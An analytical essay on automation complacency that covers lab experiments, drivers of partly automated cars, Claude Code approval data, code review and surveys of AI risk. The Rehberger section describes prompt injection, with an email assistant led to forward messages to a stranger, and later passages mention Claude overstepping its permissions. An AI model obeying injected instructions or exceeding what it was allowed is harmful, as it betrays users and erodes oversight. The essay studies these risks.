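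Parasuraman and Manzey say that complacency and automation bias both affect experts as well as beginners. They say that simple practice doesn't cure complacency, and that training or instructions can't prevent automation bias, which can influence teams as well as individuals. This is a problem for companies that rely on a short course or a notice telling staff to check the AI's work.

Some kinds of training do change how people use automation, so "can't be prevented" is a strong claim. Researchers have exposed people to a machine's failures during training, so that the first failure on the job doesn't come as a complete surprise, and found that this affects how they perform. Such training is quite different from more practice with a working machine, which mostly teaches people that it works.

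### More automation, harder failures

Machines differ in how often they fail and in how much of a job they take over. In a hospital, one system might alert a nurse to abnormal symptoms, another might offer a diagnosis, a third might recommend a treatment, and a fourth, such as an automatic pump, might deliver the drug. Each system leaves the nurse with less to do than the one before.

Researchers who combined 18 experiments comparing different degrees of automation found that more automation tended to improve performance while the machine was working, but worsen it when the machine broke down and people had to take over. They call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall.

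People tended to do better at routine work when more of it was automated, with a correlation of 0.51 across 16 of the experiments, on a scale from −1 to 1. They tended to do worse at taking over after a breakdown, with a correlation of −0.34 across nine experiments, and in five of those nine more automation made people worse. People also tended to know less about what was going on when the machine did more, but results varied, and two experiments showed the opposite pattern.

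The harm seemed greatest when the machine moved from analysing information to choosing what to do. Among experiments that included this shift, the figure for taking over fell to −0.90, but it appears to rest on only two experiments, judging by the results the researchers list for each. They recommend that people keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions where taking over matters. An AI agent that only summarises a company's emails is analysing information, while one that answers them by itself is also choosing what to do.

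Most of the participants were students, but the pattern looked the same in the three experiments with experts. Because few papers reported effect sizes, the researchers scored each experiment only by whether its differences were statistically significant. They can therefore say that more automation hurts performance when it fails, but not by how much. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results can predict how people will perform in any reasonably complex system. Like Charles Perrow, whose explanation of Three Mile Island was described earlier, they think complex systems differ from simple ones in kind.

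The lumberjack effect also differs somewhat from complacency. A pilot who takes over from a broken autopilot may fly badly because he has lost track of the aircraft or is out of practice, even if he was watching carefully. The machines in these experiments also broke down completely. An AI that is wrong in one paragraph out of fifty gives no signal to take over, so it might be harder to deal with than a machine that stops.

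### The recruiters

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua studied professionals instead of students in simulators. He hired 181 experienced recruiters to judge 44 job applications each and pick the people who were good at maths. The applications were based on an international survey of adults that included a maths test, so he could score the recruiters' choices against the test results. He randomly assigned recruiters a perfect AI, a good one, a worse one or none, and they knew which kind they had.

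He began with a mathematical model in which a recruiter can either follow the AI or make the effort to find the right answer herself. Suppose she gains 1 from a correct decision and loses 0.1 from the effort of checking. If the AI is 85 per cent likely to be right about a candidate, she does better by checking, because she gets 0.9 instead of 0.85, and she is always right. If the AI is 95 per cent likely to be right, she does better by following it, but she is wrong one time in twenty, so the better AI leads to worse decisions. In the full model, accuracy is perfect when the AI is useless, because the recruiter always checks, and when the AI is perfect, because it makes no mistakes, but it is lower in between.

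But the recruiter in this example isn't making a mistake, because she is better off with the 95 per cent AI than with the 85 per cent one, even after counting her errors. Her employer loses only if an error costs the company more than it costs her. The company could fix this incentive problem by paying her more for accuracy or by asking somebody else to check a sample.

In the experiment, recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with the worse one. They spent less time on each application and were more likely to accept the AI's choice automatically. Recruiters with the worse AI improved over time. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect. They tended to think for themselves, which was useful with a poor AI but a disadvantage with a perfect one.

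Collins (2024) draws nearly the opposite lesson in a blog post, *Human-AI collaboration*. The better AI alone was right about 85 per cent of the time, and the worse one about 75 per cent. By his reading of the paper's results, recruiters were right 72.3 per cent of the time without AI, 75.4 per cent with the worse AI and 74.4 per cent with the better one. If his figures are correct, recruiters with the better AI must have overruled at least one in eight of its correct recommendations, and they would have been right more often if they had accepted everything it recommended. He concludes that employers should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one.

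Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. The gap is one percentage point, and he says it is statistically significant only on a measure that combines recruiters' decisions with their confidence, and then only barely. He is more confident in the findings about time and effort. The descriptions of the two AIs also differed in wording as well as numbers. One was said to have performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", the other to have performed "well" and made "some mistakes", so it is unclear which part of the description made recruiters relax.

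I think Collins is right about accuracy but too quick to argue for removing people. When an AI picks applicants who are good at maths, someone can look up whether it was right, and an employer can learn most of what it needs to know from the AI's average score. The danger in Bostrom's and Karnofsky's stories comes from an AI that does well on average but fails in a way the average doesn't reveal. We can't decide whether to keep a human check on such a system by comparing test scores.

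The recruiters also read how good their AI was instead of finding out by using it, so the experiment can't show whether a run of good results makes people check less. It does suggest that people put in less effort when they believe an AI is better. This matters for new models because a company usually announces each one as better than the last before anyone has had much chance to test it.

### When checking less is sensible

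The human-factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 to calling such people complacent. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on air safety, quotes them as saying that to do so "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". They argue that because attention is limited, someone watching several things should rarely check the ones that rarely fail. She will then miss some failures even if she divides her attention perfectly.

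Suppose an editor can read 100 pages a day, and two translation machines each produce 100 pages a day. Machine A makes a serious error on one page in ten and machine B on one page in a thousand. She catches about ten errors a day if she reads only A's pages, and about five if she splits her time equally. So she should read only A's pages, even though she will miss all of B's errors, about one every ten days. A psychologist who measured only how many of B's errors she caught might call her complacent.

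But if B translated dosage instructions for medicines, so that one of its errors did more than 100 times as much harm as one of A's, she should spend the day on B instead.

It also depends on B staying the same. If somebody replaces B with a new version that makes an error on one page in ten, an editor who reads none of its pages won't find out. Suppose she reads ten of B's pages every day instead of ten of A's. She catches about one fewer error a day while B is unchanged, but if the bad version replaces it, she has about a 65 per cent chance of seeing an error on the first day and almost 90 per cent by the end of the second. How many of B's pages she should read depends on how likely B is to change and how bad the change could be. It can make sense to check a machine rarely, but it hardly ever makes sense to stop checking when someone keeps replacing the machine.

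Counting missed failures therefore can't show whether people were complacent or were sensibly checking only some of the time. Researchers have to compare how often people look with how often they ought to, given how often the machine fails, how serious a failure is and what else they could do with the time. People can learn the failure rate only from experience or by being told, so researchers also have to track what participants had reason to believe at each point. Ideally, they would make the machine less reliable partway through, without telling participants, and measure how long people took to notice.

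Most of the evidence above does not meet this standard. Parasuraman and colleagues and Bailey and Scerbo judged participants by the failures they caught, even though the participants also had other worthwhile work to do. The researchers who combined the 18 experiments sometimes counted people's errors as evidence that they had lost track of the situation, which assumes part of what a critic like Moray would want them to show.

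The results for the changing machine in the first simulator experiment partly answer the objection. The constantly unreliable machine failed more often, on average, than the one that alternated between good and bad periods, so sensible people should have watched it at least as closely. If participants caught fewer of its failures, as the overall comparison between constant and changing machines suggests, then saving attention can't be the whole explanation. One possible reply is that a changing machine is worth watching just to find out what state it is in.

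Dell'Acqua came closest to measuring what the objection requires. He recorded which parts of each application recruiters opened and how long they spent on it, told them roughly how good their AI was, and knew the right answers. But he didn't assign a value to the recruiters' time or to a bad hire, so his results can't show how much checking would have been best. They do show that people can misjudge when to overrule an AI as well as how much attention to give, because the recruiters with the better AI saved effort on many applications but overruled it too often on others.

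## How checking changes over months of real use

In laboratory experiments on complacency, people watched a machine for a few sessions, and its failures couldn't hurt them. Drivers of partly automated cars use the same system for weeks or years, and missing a failure can kill them. This gives them a strong reason to keep checking, so cars are a hard test of the claim that people check a machine less as they get used to it.

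### Drivers after a month

A partly automated car keeps to its lane and holds its distance from the car in front, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American car insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent such cars to volunteers and recorded their driving for four weeks. *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) covers ten people who drove a Volvo with a system called Pilot Assist. When they first got the car, they were about as attentive with the system on as with it off. After a month, they were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel.

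IIHS first published a smaller rise in disengagement, then issued these corrected figures after finding mistakes in how researchers had coded the video. The ratios are imprecise because the study had only ten drivers, and a rare behavior that becomes 17 times as frequent may still be rare.

Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, applied the same analysis to 29 volunteers. Two groups totalling 20 drivers were more likely to be distracted or driving hands-free in the second half of the month than in the first. The other nine, chosen because they drove a lot on highways, were highly distracted from the start. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), they were distracted more than 30 per cent of the time they used the system. Reagan and colleagues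 suggest that people who mostly drive where the system works well may come to rely on it almost at once. But the nine also had newer software, and they may have been less attentive drivers to begin with.

An editor with two translation machines can reasonably check only a few pages from the better one, but a driver has to watch the road almost constantly even if the system rarely fails, because she may have only a few seconds to react when the car drifts out of its lane. Looking at a phone for a third of the journey is therefore hard to defend as calibrated trust.

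Carmakers try to keep drivers attentive with reminders. In another IIHS study, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla for a month. The car measured attention only by the turning force on the steering wheel. If it detected none, it showed a message, then sounded alarms, and finally slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of the system for the rest of the trip. Over about 12,000 miles with the system on, the drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. For about half of the warnings, the driver had a hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough.

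Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first reminders rose by 26 per cent, while the rate of escalated alarms fell by 64 per cent. Alarms fell because drivers had learned how long they could ignore a reminder before it escalated, not because they had become more careful. They looked away from the road more often around the reminders, and they took their hands off the wheel again sooner once a reminder stopped.

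Better designs may help drivers stay attentive. In tests for IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, a driver looked away from the road while holding a foam block in both hands. A Lexus system gave audible and visual alerts after four seconds and began an emergency slowdown after 16, while seven other systems took more than 15 seconds to give two kinds of alert at once. Some cars also let the driver steer a little within the lane without switching the system off. According to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, owners of these cars were 40 to 48 per cent less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous. Owners may not do what they say, though, and people who prefer to keep steering may choose such cars.

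### Programmers and their agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how people supervise AI agents over time. It analyses logs from Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which reads and edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user had turned on auto-approval.

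People with fewer than 50 sessions of experience let the agent act without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with about ten sessions interrupted it in 5 per cent of turns (a turn runs from the user's instruction until the agent stops), and more experienced people did so in about 9 per cent.

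Experienced users may be checking less, as the Volvo drivers did. Anthropic thinks they mostly check differently, by letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. But a user who no longer approves each action may be supervising the agent as well as before, or may have stopped paying attention.

The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of attention than it seems. Someone who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing, so she has little need to interrupt it. Interruptions would therefore rise among people who stopped approving each step, even if they paid less attention. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* takes the figures to mean that experienced users don't step in much more often. People also interrupt for reasons other than catching trouble. In 32 per cent of interruptions they were correcting the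 agent or giving it missing technical information, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the 32 per cent also holds for experienced users, they correct the agent or give it missing information in about three turns out of a hundred.

Anthropic published the two rates separately, so the people who interrupt more may not be the same people who let the agent run freely. Interrupting also works only when the user has time to act, as when an agent is slowly rewriting the wrong file. It doesn't help if the agent has already deleted a database.

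The best evidence for the kinder interpretation, that people sensibly step in less when the agent needs less help, comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, so failures that looked like successes would have raised the measured success rate.

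Anthropic found no sign that people who let an agent work alone for longer become cautious again when a new model replaces it. The longest turns, meaning the longest one in a thousand stretches of uninterrupted work, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, which Anthropic takes as a sign that better models are not the whole explanation and that users may be building up trust. It also fits the worry that users carry their trust in earlier models over to new ones. The evidence is thin, because weekly averages would hide a brief pause, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

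### Permission requests

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, puts the figure at 93 per cent and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

A high approval rate doesn't show this by itself. If only one command in a hundred is dangerous, a perfectly careful user approves 99 per cent. The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents before it starts work, which is more telling. They evidently read some of what the agent shows them, although they may reject a plan because they dislike the approach rather than because it is unsafe.

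To test people's attention, Anthropic had a research company pay 1,053 testers to do coding work with the agent. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Only 143, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. Testers caught about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

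The fall from 17 to 5 per cent is consistent with habituation. But five out of six testers missed the danger even early on, so repetition within a session explains only a small part of the failure. Some may have learned to click through such requests long before the study, and some may not have recognised the danger. They also had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, and people might check a command more carefully if it could erase their own work.

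Behaviour outside the experiment suggests that many users don't check carefully. By 2026, 62 per cent of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or told it not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

In August 2026 Anthropic stopped asking most individual subscribers and small teams to approve each action by default. Another AI program now screens the actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. It blocked 89 per cent of the commands in the experiment, so on this evidence the change replaces a check that people had largely stopped carrying out with a better one. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, because users get more work out of its agent when they don't have to approve each step. In an earlier Anthropic test on 52 real cases in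 which Claude had overstepped, the program missed 17 per cent. Anthropic said then that the switch is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

### Motives, stakes and the people who quit

A log records that someone stopped approving each step, but not why. She may trust the agent, be tired of clicking, or have a deadline. She may also have moved the agent into a sandbox where it can't damage anything, in which case she has replaced one precaution with another. Claude Code's original settings also made everyone start by approving each action, so people who never wanted to do so would look in the data as if they had gradually come to trust the agent.

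The stakes matter as much as the motive. A programmer might let the agent run freely on a hobby project and still approve every step on her company's payment system. Anthropic had Claude rate the risk of about a million actions that agents took through its public interface for developers. Most were rated low-risk, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. But Anthropic can't see how experienced those users are, so it can't tell whether people relax more on dangerous or harmless work. People were involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones. Approving every step of a long task is tedious, so people may check least on the tasks where mistakes are hardest to spot.

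The share of users who let an agent run freely may also rise because careful users quit. Suppose 100 people try an agent. Twenty always let it run freely, and 80 always approve each step. Fifty of the 80 get tired of clicking and quit, so 20 of the 50 who remain let it run freely. An analyst who compares newcomers with long-standing users would see the share double from 20 to 40 per cent, although nobody had become less careful.

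This could explain part of Anthropic's result. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. They probably differed from the typical newcomer from their first day. The car trials avoid this problem because researchers followed the same drivers from week to week. Anthropic could do the same by reporting only on people who stayed, from their first session to their latest.

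### Review of AI-written code

Programmers usually propose a change to shared software as a pull request, which a colleague can read before the change goes in. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed, and ten months later they had roughly doubled it.

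| Measure | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Share that a human reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Share that went into the software | 91% | 85% |

The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. If the earlier review rate of 89% applied then, humans reviewed about 2.4 times as many as before (0.68 × 3.1 ÷ 0.89), and the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold (0.32 × 3.1 ÷ 0.11). The number of reviewers grew by only half. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many as before without commenting.

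The details point more towards overload than towards staff having come to trust AI. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those that the company labelled as AI-written were just as likely as the others to get a human review. They also drew about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to the merge, when the change goes into the software, even after allowing for their size. Reviewers were, if anything, slightly more wary of AI's work. Late in the period the company also began to let some changes through on AI review and automatic approval alone, so the lower standard for human review was company policy rather than neglect by individuals.

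According to He and colleagues, there was no sudden drop in quality, though they can't rule out hidden problems. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is decent evidence that AI-written code wasn't breaking things every day. It could mean that AI reviewers caught as much as people used to, or that people never caught very much.

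Rare, serious faults wouldn't show up in these figures. If one change in 20,000 opened a dangerous security hole, the study's 196,212 pull requests would contain about ten. Even if developers found and reversed all ten, the reversal rate would barely change. A company could start reviewing less because its staff had no time, then look at its steady quality figures and decide it had never needed the reviews. NASA's launch schedule and record of safe flights reinforced each other in a similar way.

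Other evidence on code review varies with which people and projects are counted. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers software projects at 224 organisations that work on AI. Throughout the period, people reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap vanished when the figures were weighted by contributor, so it may come from a few people who submit many pull requests. Among people who later ran fleets of agents, the rate was about 50 per cent in early 2024, before such tools existed, and then fell below 30. In projects that were active throughout, it fell only to about 40, so newer projects with looser habits explain perhaps half of the drop.

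*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests people made with AI in open-source projects closed without explicit review. Contributors who didn't own the code they were changing got theirs approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. A cautious project would check a stranger's code more closely. But this compares groups of contributors, so it doesn't show whether reviewers used to be stricter.

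### Confidence and skill

Usage logs reveal little about what people are thinking, so researchers have also asked them. In 2025, researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed people who use generative AI in their jobs. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own abilities reported more. Respondents also said their thinking had shifted from gathering information towards verifying the AI's output, which resembles the change Anthropic describes among programmers. The researchers surveyed people only once, so the results can't show that confidence grew with use or that it caused people to think less. People may instead have felt confident about easy tasks that needed little thought.

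A person can also get worse at catching trouble without checking any less. In 2025, researchers in Poland studied doctors who perform colonoscopies, using a camera to look for growths in the bowel that may turn into cancer. Their hospitals had introduced an AI that marks suspicious areas on the screen. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found such growths in a smaller share of patients after they had become used to working with it than before it was introduced.

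This is different from complacency, since the doctors had no AI to trust too much in those examinations. Their skill may have faded from lack of practice, or they may have kept it but searched less intently because they were used to having help. The researchers didn't assign patients or doctors at random, so changes in the patients or in the doctors' workload could also explain part of the fall.

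Lost attention and lost skill need different remedies. A reminder can bring back a driver's attention, but it can't help a doctor who no longer recognises a growth. She would need regular practice without the AI. Programmers who review code they could no longer write may come to need the same kind of practice. They might read every line and still miss the fault, while the logs would show that a human had reviewed all the code.

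### Rehberger's warning about AI agents

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, thinks companies are already making NASA's mistake with AI agents. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, discusses Rehberger's essay *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Rehberger's main concern is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document for an agent to read and follow. For example, an assistant asked to summarise someone's email might obey a line in one message telling it to forward the rest to a stranger.

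Rehberger argues that a model won't reliably follow instructions, especially when an attacker is involved, yet companies treat its output as dependable and let it trigger actions with real consequences. Because this usually goes well, he says, they relax and begin to skip human oversight, confusing "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". Willison, who had been worrying about the same thing, asks whether anyone will care about prompt injection before an attack does real economic harm and makes headlines.

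This argument comes from practice rather than measurement, but its point about attacks is strong. Unlike a bolt, an attacker can choose when to cause a failure. Few people will try to hijack agents that can only draft emails, but many more will try once agents can move money. A clean record from the early years is therefore weak evidence about the later ones, as in the example where the hazard doubles. Rehberger's explanation of why companies take the risk is less certain, because customer demand for agents that act without supervision could also explain it.

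Companies can test their agents instead of pointing to a clean record. Before Anthropic made automatic screening the default, an outside firm tried 72 hidden-instruction attacks ten times each on three of Anthropic's models, and none succeeded. If repeated attempts at the same attack tend to end the same way, the test is closer to 72 independent trials than 720, and the rule of three puts the upper bound on the success rate at about 4 per cent. That bound also applies only to the kinds of attack the firm thought of.

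In July 2026, Willison posted a conversation in which Thariq, who works at Anthropic, recalled reading permission requests when he first used Claude Code. He said it felt as if auto mode had always been there, and he no longer remembered pressing the button to allow an action. Auto mode has its own check, so he hasn't necessarily become less safe. But approving each action was the normal way to use Claude Code only about a year earlier, and people who forget a precaution are unlikely to ask whether they still need it.

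## Surveys of worry about AI as use has spread

Pollsters ask people directly how they feel about AI, which usage logs can't show, and they began before most people had used a chatbot. If safe experience reduces worry, their surveys should show people worrying less as AI use spreads.

### How researchers measure perceived risk

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to use statistics to estimate how much risk people accept. He assumed that society had found a sensible balance between risks and benefits by trial and error, so people had accepted the risks they lived with. According to Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, he concluded that people tolerate about 1,000 times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from equally beneficial things they don't choose, such as food preservatives.

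But people may also live with a risk because nobody asked them about it. In *How safe is safe enough*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) therefore asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands to judge 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. Some participants ranked them by the risk of dying, gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion. Others did the same for benefits. Everyone then said whether each risk was acceptable or how many times safer it ought to be, and rated each hazard on nine seven-point scales, such as how new the risk was and how much people dreaded it.

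The ratings overlapped a good deal. For example, hazards that people saw as voluntary also tended to look controllable and well known. Factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying dimensions behind overlapping ratings, produced two. *Dread* is high for hazards that people can't control, that kill many at once and that provoke a gut reaction. *Unfamiliarity*, which the researchers called unknown risk, is high for hazards that are new, slow to show their effects and poorly understood.

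In *Rating the Risks*, a study by the same team, people rated nuclear power at or near the extreme on every scale that measured an undesirable quality. X-rays also involve radiation, but people found them more familiar and dreaded them less. Experts' ratings of risk closely followed the number of deaths a hazard caused each year, while laypeople's followed it only loosely. Slovic and colleagues report that laypeople can estimate yearly deaths fairly well when asked, so ignorance doesn't fully explain the difference. When laypeople judge "risk", they also consider things like the chance of a catastrophe.

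### Do people get used to hazards?

Peter Sandman, a consultant on risk communication, thinks familiarity with a risk usually makes people less worried about it. Sandman (2012), in *Managing Risk Familiarity*, argues that the most dangerous driver is a teenager with a year's experience, who is no longer nervous but is still unskilled and far too confident. He admits there are exceptions. Most neighbours of a noisy factory stop noticing the noise, but a few find it more unbearable every month until they move away or start a protest group.

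This is a practitioner's opinion, and the survey research supports only part of it. Unfamiliarity is one of two dimensions in that research. The other, dread, better predicts how risky people think something is and how strictly they want governments to regulate it. Handguns and cars are familiar, yet laypeople in the early studies rated both as highly risky.

Slovic and colleagues also checked whether the pattern held from person to person. Among 95 laypeople, those who thought a hazard was old or well understood were hardly any less likely to call it risky, but those who thought its accidents were more often fatal tended to rate it as riskier for 22 of the 30 hazards. Single ratings are noisy, though, and where people mostly agree about a hazard, there is little difference to explain.

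Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) came closer to testing change over time. In *What makes risk acceptable*, they repeated the 1978 study, using the same 30 hazards, with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013.

| Average across the 30 hazards | 1978 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| How old and familiar the risk is (7 = old) | 4.41 | 5.33 |
| How little the people exposed know about it (7 = not known) | 3.78 | 2.99 |
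| How much people dread it (7 = dread) | 2.85 | 2.84 |
| Share of judgments that the hazard "should be safer" | 50% | 26% |
| Share of judgments that the present risk is acceptable | 40% | 66% |

Over 35 years, the hazards became more familiar but no less dreaded, yet people became about half as likely to want them safer. Fox-Glassman and Weber think this is more likely because many of the hazards really had become safer than because people's standards had slipped. Smoking rates in the United States had nearly halved, and gun deaths per person had fallen by about a third. The Oregon volunteers may also have been stricter than the average American to begin with.

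Handguns are the oddest case. The 2013 participants rated them the riskiest of the 30 items, but on average wanted almost no reduction in the risk. That average may combine people who want guns to be far safer with people who would accept more risk. Still, in 1978 a higher perceived risk went with a significantly stronger wish to reduce it, and across all the hazards in 2013 it no longer did.

### Where AI falls

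AI doesn't have a single place on the two dimensions of dread and unfamiliarity. A spam filter is familiar, and few people dread it. A superintelligence that escaped human control would be new, poorly understood, uncontrollable and possibly fatal to everyone, so it would rank above nuclear power on both. Most people's idea of "AI" lies somewhere in between, and a pollster who asks about "AI" can't tell which kind a respondent has in mind.

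Recent studies of AI in this tradition, such as *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), deal mainly with how people weigh risks against benefits instead. In the first, expected benefits affected how people valued AI more than expected risks did. The second cites a common pattern in which people see useful technologies as safer. If that holds for AI, people could come to think it safer because it saves them time, without learning anything about its dangers.

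The evidence for this pattern is mixed. Fox-Glassman and Weber found no relation between a hazard's perceived risk and its perceived benefit. But each participant judged either risks or benefits and was told to ignore the other, so participants' liking for a technology had less chance to affect their view of its risks.

Sandman adds that it matters how familiar something feels. He describes an experiment in which students rated the danger of ten made-up food additives. They thought additives with hard-to-pronounce names, such as Hnegripitrom, were newer and more hazardous than ones like Magnalroxate. A chatbot answers in ordinary, polite language, so it may feel familiar even to people who don't know how it works.

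Unfamiliarity may matter most when something goes wrong. The accident at Three Mile Island killed nobody immediately, but it led to stricter regulation and changed the nuclear industry. Slovic and colleagues explain this by treating accidents as signals. People learn nothing new about buses when one skids on ice, but when badly designed steering causes a crash in a new model of car, they learn that every car of that model may be dangerous. The researchers asked 78 students to rate, for each of 30 hazards, how much of a warning an accident with one or two deaths would be. The ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with dread and 0.71 with unfamiliarity, and a multiple correlation of 0.92 with the two together.

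This supports Stefan Schubert's argument that harm from a strange and growing technology would frighten people more than an oil spill. It also suggests that safe experience could do damage without changing everyday worry. If people come to feel they understand AI, the next accident may seem more like a bus crash on ice, and so less alarming. However, the students were comparing different hazards at one time, and nobody has shown that the same hazard becomes less shocking as it grows familiar.

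### Do people who use AI more worry less?

People who know AI best seem less worried about it. In *Perception Gaps*, academic AI experts saw less risk and more benefit in AI than the general public did. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence*, which covers 64 studies, lists familiarity among the main influences on how risky people think AI is. Michael Horowitz and colleagues surveyed American adults in 2018 and 2020 and found that people who knew more about AI were more willing to accept uses such as self-driving cars, but that people were warier of machines that took over tasks they were used to doing themselves.

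Comparing users with non-users can't show that using AI makes anyone worry less. Suppose that 40 people in a hundred rate their worry about AI at 3 out of 10 and sign up for a chatbot, while the other 60 rate it at 7 and don't. Users will then be less than half as worried as non-users, even if using the chatbot changed nobody's mind. Sandman says that the people who live nearest to a controversial factory often object to it least, mostly because they are familiar with it. But he adds that they also tend to benefit most from it, and that anyone who couldn't stand it may have left.

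Young adults use chatbots more than older people do, but they also worry more. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes an October 2026 poll for ABC News and the Washington Post in which 65 per cent of Americans under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53 per cent of those aged 40 and over. Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* found that their excitement was falling as well. This doesn't prove that use makes people worry, since young adults are also starting their careers, and those who use AI most may still be the least worried. But any calming effect of use is too weak to outweigh whatever else is troubling them.

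### American opinion since 2021

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked the same question since 2021: does the increased use of AI in daily life make you feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both? Pew's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* reports the answers.

| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
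|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The share of respondents concerned about AI rose by 14 points between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, during ChatGPT's first year, and then stayed almost level. Meanwhile, the share of American adults who had tried ChatGPT roughly doubled between 2023 and 2025, to about a third. The latest two-point rise in concern could be chance, since Pew Research Center's 2026 survey has a margin of error of 1.8 points and the 2025 survey has a margin too.

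These surveys fit poorly with the expectation that people would relax as AI spread. Matthew Barnett expects fear to grow as AI spreads, which matches the rise in worry in 2023, but worry did not keep rising over the next three years.

The question asks people to weigh concern against excitement, though, so they can switch to "more concerned" without becoming more worried. For example, someone whose excitement fell from 7 out of 10 in 2021 to 3 in 2026 as the novelty wore off, and whose concern fell from 6 to 5, would move from "more excited" to "more concerned" despite being less worried. The share who said they were more excited halved over the period, so some of the change could be due to boredom.

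Gallup asks whether AI does more harm than good. The share answering "more harm" fell from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2024, while Pew's figure hardly moved. Most of Gallup's respondents chose the neutral answer, which suggests that many people had no firm view. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys for Our World in Data and found that the wording and the choice of answers affect the results. Only 9 per cent chose the positive answer in Pew's and Gallup's surveys, which offer a middle option. In the ABC poll, where nearly everyone answered either "good" or "bad", 42 per cent said that AI was good for society. All five surveys still had more negative answers than positive.

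Each of these series compares one year's average with the next, so it can't show whether individuals changed their minds. If 10 people in a hundred become calmer through using AI and 10 others become frightened by the news, the average stays the same. Separating these effects requires a panel study, which questions the same people repeatedly. A researcher could then compare those who start using AI during the study with those who don't, and see whose worry changes afterwards. Pew Research Center is well placed to do this because it draws its respondents from a standing panel, the American Trends Panel, and asks them about both their chatbot use and their worries. But its yearly figures compare whole samples, so for now there is little direct evidence for or against the claim that using AI calms individuals.

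### Jobs, misuse and loss of control

"Concerned about AI" covers many different fears. The ABC poll asked about several separately.

| Possible result of the growth of AI | Share of Americans who see a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| Loss of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to make decisions without AI | 62% |
| More economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

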